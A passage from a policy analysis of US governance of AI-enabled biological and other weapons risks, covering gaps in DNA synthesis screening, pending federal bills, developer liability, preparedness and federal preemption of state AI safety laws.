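The policy's most serious gap is that it covers only people who take federal research money. Aum Shinrikyo paid for its own weapons programme, and a group like it could still buy from a supplier that serves only private customers and does no screening. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but nothing requires them to. The policy does reach scientists on federal grants, but a scientist who wanted to cause harm, like the suspect in the 2001 letter attacks, might already have access to a dangerous agent and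 not need to order any DNA.

### Making screening universal and effective

Wider coverage would not solve the problem of recognising new threats. Screening software mostly looks for similarity to known pathogens and toxins, and CSIS expects lists of known agents to miss AI-generated ones over time. It recommends judging a sequence partly by what it would do. This is difficult for the same reason as virus design: nobody can yet reliably predict how a whole virus will behave from its sequence.

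Sentinel Bio, a foundation that helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a particular dangerous order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would still get the order through 28% of the time, and a buyer who knew which suppliers would miss it would get it through every time.

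Monrad and colleagues therefore also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures shouldn't reveal which suppliers might let an order through. The state AI laws take the opposite approach. Publishing a supplier's failure rate would put pressure on it to improve, but until it did, an attacker would know which supplier to try. Confidential inspections with real penalties suit this problem better than public reports.

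No American rule can directly bind every foreign supplier. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to US–China talks on AI. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more optimistic, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American standards for all their customers. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are pursuing their own screening measures.

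A federal screening law could at least cover the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill also includes audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, which lists several competing bills. NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, cover sales to foreign customers, and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

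That would also make the rules more durable. The executive branch set the current policy, so a later president could rewrite it, as Trump did with Biden's.

### Liability

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Unlike the state AI laws, an ordinary negligence claim has no compute or revenue threshold, so a person injured in an attack could sue the maker of a small specialised model as well as OpenAI or Google.

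The injured person would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure more likely than not caused the harm. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5%, three in every five successful attacks would have failed without it. On those figures alone, AI probably caused any given success. But if AI raises the chance from 2% to 3%, only one success in three depended on it, and the claim would probably fail. The pooled estimate for the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, a 1.32-fold increase, implies that about one success in four depended on AI. Chat records from the attack might be stronger evidence than these averages, if the developer had kept them.

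Even a plaintiff who wins can't recover more than the company has. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators of American reactors to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, while limiting their liability. A similar scheme for AI would give insurers a reason to examine developers' safeguards, but they would find it very hard to set premiums because no attack of this kind has happened and estimates of its likelihood vary enormously.

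SB 53 creates no new liability, so victims would have to rely on existing law. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack will test how far public nuisance law applies to AI developers, though a foreign developer with no American assets could ignore a judgment.

### Preparing for an attack that succeeds

Vaccines, disease surveillance and hospital capacity reduce the harm from an attack, whatever its source. They also help in natural outbreaks, so the spending is worthwhile even if nobody ever uses AI to make a weapon. Halving the deaths from an engineered epidemic would reduce expected deaths by as much as halving the chance that one occurs. Righetti's model puts expected deaths at 14,000 a year, so either change would prevent 7,000 of them.

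Gronvall regards DNA screening as only one of many tools and would put more money into vaccine research and hospital preparation. But IFP warns that regulatory approvals and public resistance can delay the delivery of countermeasures to billions of people for years, and that an attack in the near future would lead to much the same lockdowns as Covid-19. It therefore sees screening as a way to gain time while defences improve.

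Preparation differs for the other weapons. Victims of a chemical attack may need treatment within minutes, so trained paramedics and stocks of antidotes matter more than new research. After a dirty bomb, quick and accurate public information could prevent much of the panic. No level of preparation makes a nuclear explosion tolerable, though hospitals can save some of the injured.

### Why so much depends on the federal government

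The federal government controls most of the materials for these weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses many radioactive sources, though it delegates much of this work to states, and the Department of Energy guards nuclear weapons materials and secrets. Federal agencies also decide which laboratories may hold the most dangerous pathogens. A state can't give its officials access to classified information, inspect cargo at the border or sign a treaty with China.

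Federal control is not always effective. In July 2023 Congress let the main programme for protecting dangerous chemicals at industrial sites expire. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the Defense Department shipped live samples of a dangerous bacterium to laboratories in several states and abroad for years. It adds that border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. That weakens any attempt to enforce rules on imported DNA.

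Federal funding also gives the government influence over research. In July 2026 the administration published a policy on high-risk life sciences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, saying some research is too risky to pursue, including "international research lacking appropriate oversight". At least one of the five projects Anthropic reported involved plans to enhance a virus. A funding rule could stop such work at an American university, but not at a foreign institute that takes no American money.

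### Preemption

Congress can displace state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. In the order, Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws and called for a proposal for a federal law that would replace conflicting state rules.

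The order did not cancel SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to override them. Its lawyers could argue that a state places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce when it regulates models sold across the country. But a broad challenge of this kind is harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.

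Legislative proposals since the order include the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and an outline of floor preemption from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts in November 2026. A federal floor displaces only weaker state laws, while a ceiling displaces stronger ones too. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical incidents within seven days but did not require audits. As a ceiling, this law would end the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois and Illinois's annual audits. As a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline and leave the other state requirements in place.

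Other comparisons are harder. A state might require less detail in companies' safety frameworks than Congress does but give more employees whistleblower protection. If a federal floor applied to the law as a whole, someone would have to decide which law was stronger overall. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be simpler, though companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. SB 53 already allows something similar for incident reporting, because California's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

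Supporters of a single national rule want to spare companies three sets of deadlines and filings, which could grow to fifty. They can also argue that a federal regulator could more easily hire specialists and could combine companies' test results with classified intelligence. A national law would also apply in the 47 states that have not passed one of these Acts.

The first argument for state action is that Congress has not passed such a law. Federal policy on AI and biology has also been unstable. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, and after Trump ordered a replacement for the DNA framework, about 18 months passed before it was published. Meanwhile, states created binding duties and learned from one another, as when Illinois added audits to California's model. If Congress now adopted SB 53 as a national standard that states could not exceed, it would lock in weaknesses that California's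 own advisers have already proposed to correct.

The argument about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for some controls than for others. DNA screening in one state does little if a buyer can use a supplier in the next, a point Gammack makes about Assembly Bill 1864, a California proposal to require screening. But people in every state can read a safety framework that a developer publishes for California, and filters that a company adds because of one state's law will usually protect people elsewhere too. States therefore lose little by acting separately on disclosure, and a national law would improve on theirs mainly if it required more.

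As of late November 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law that displaces the three state Acts or requires every supplier to screen DNA orders. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
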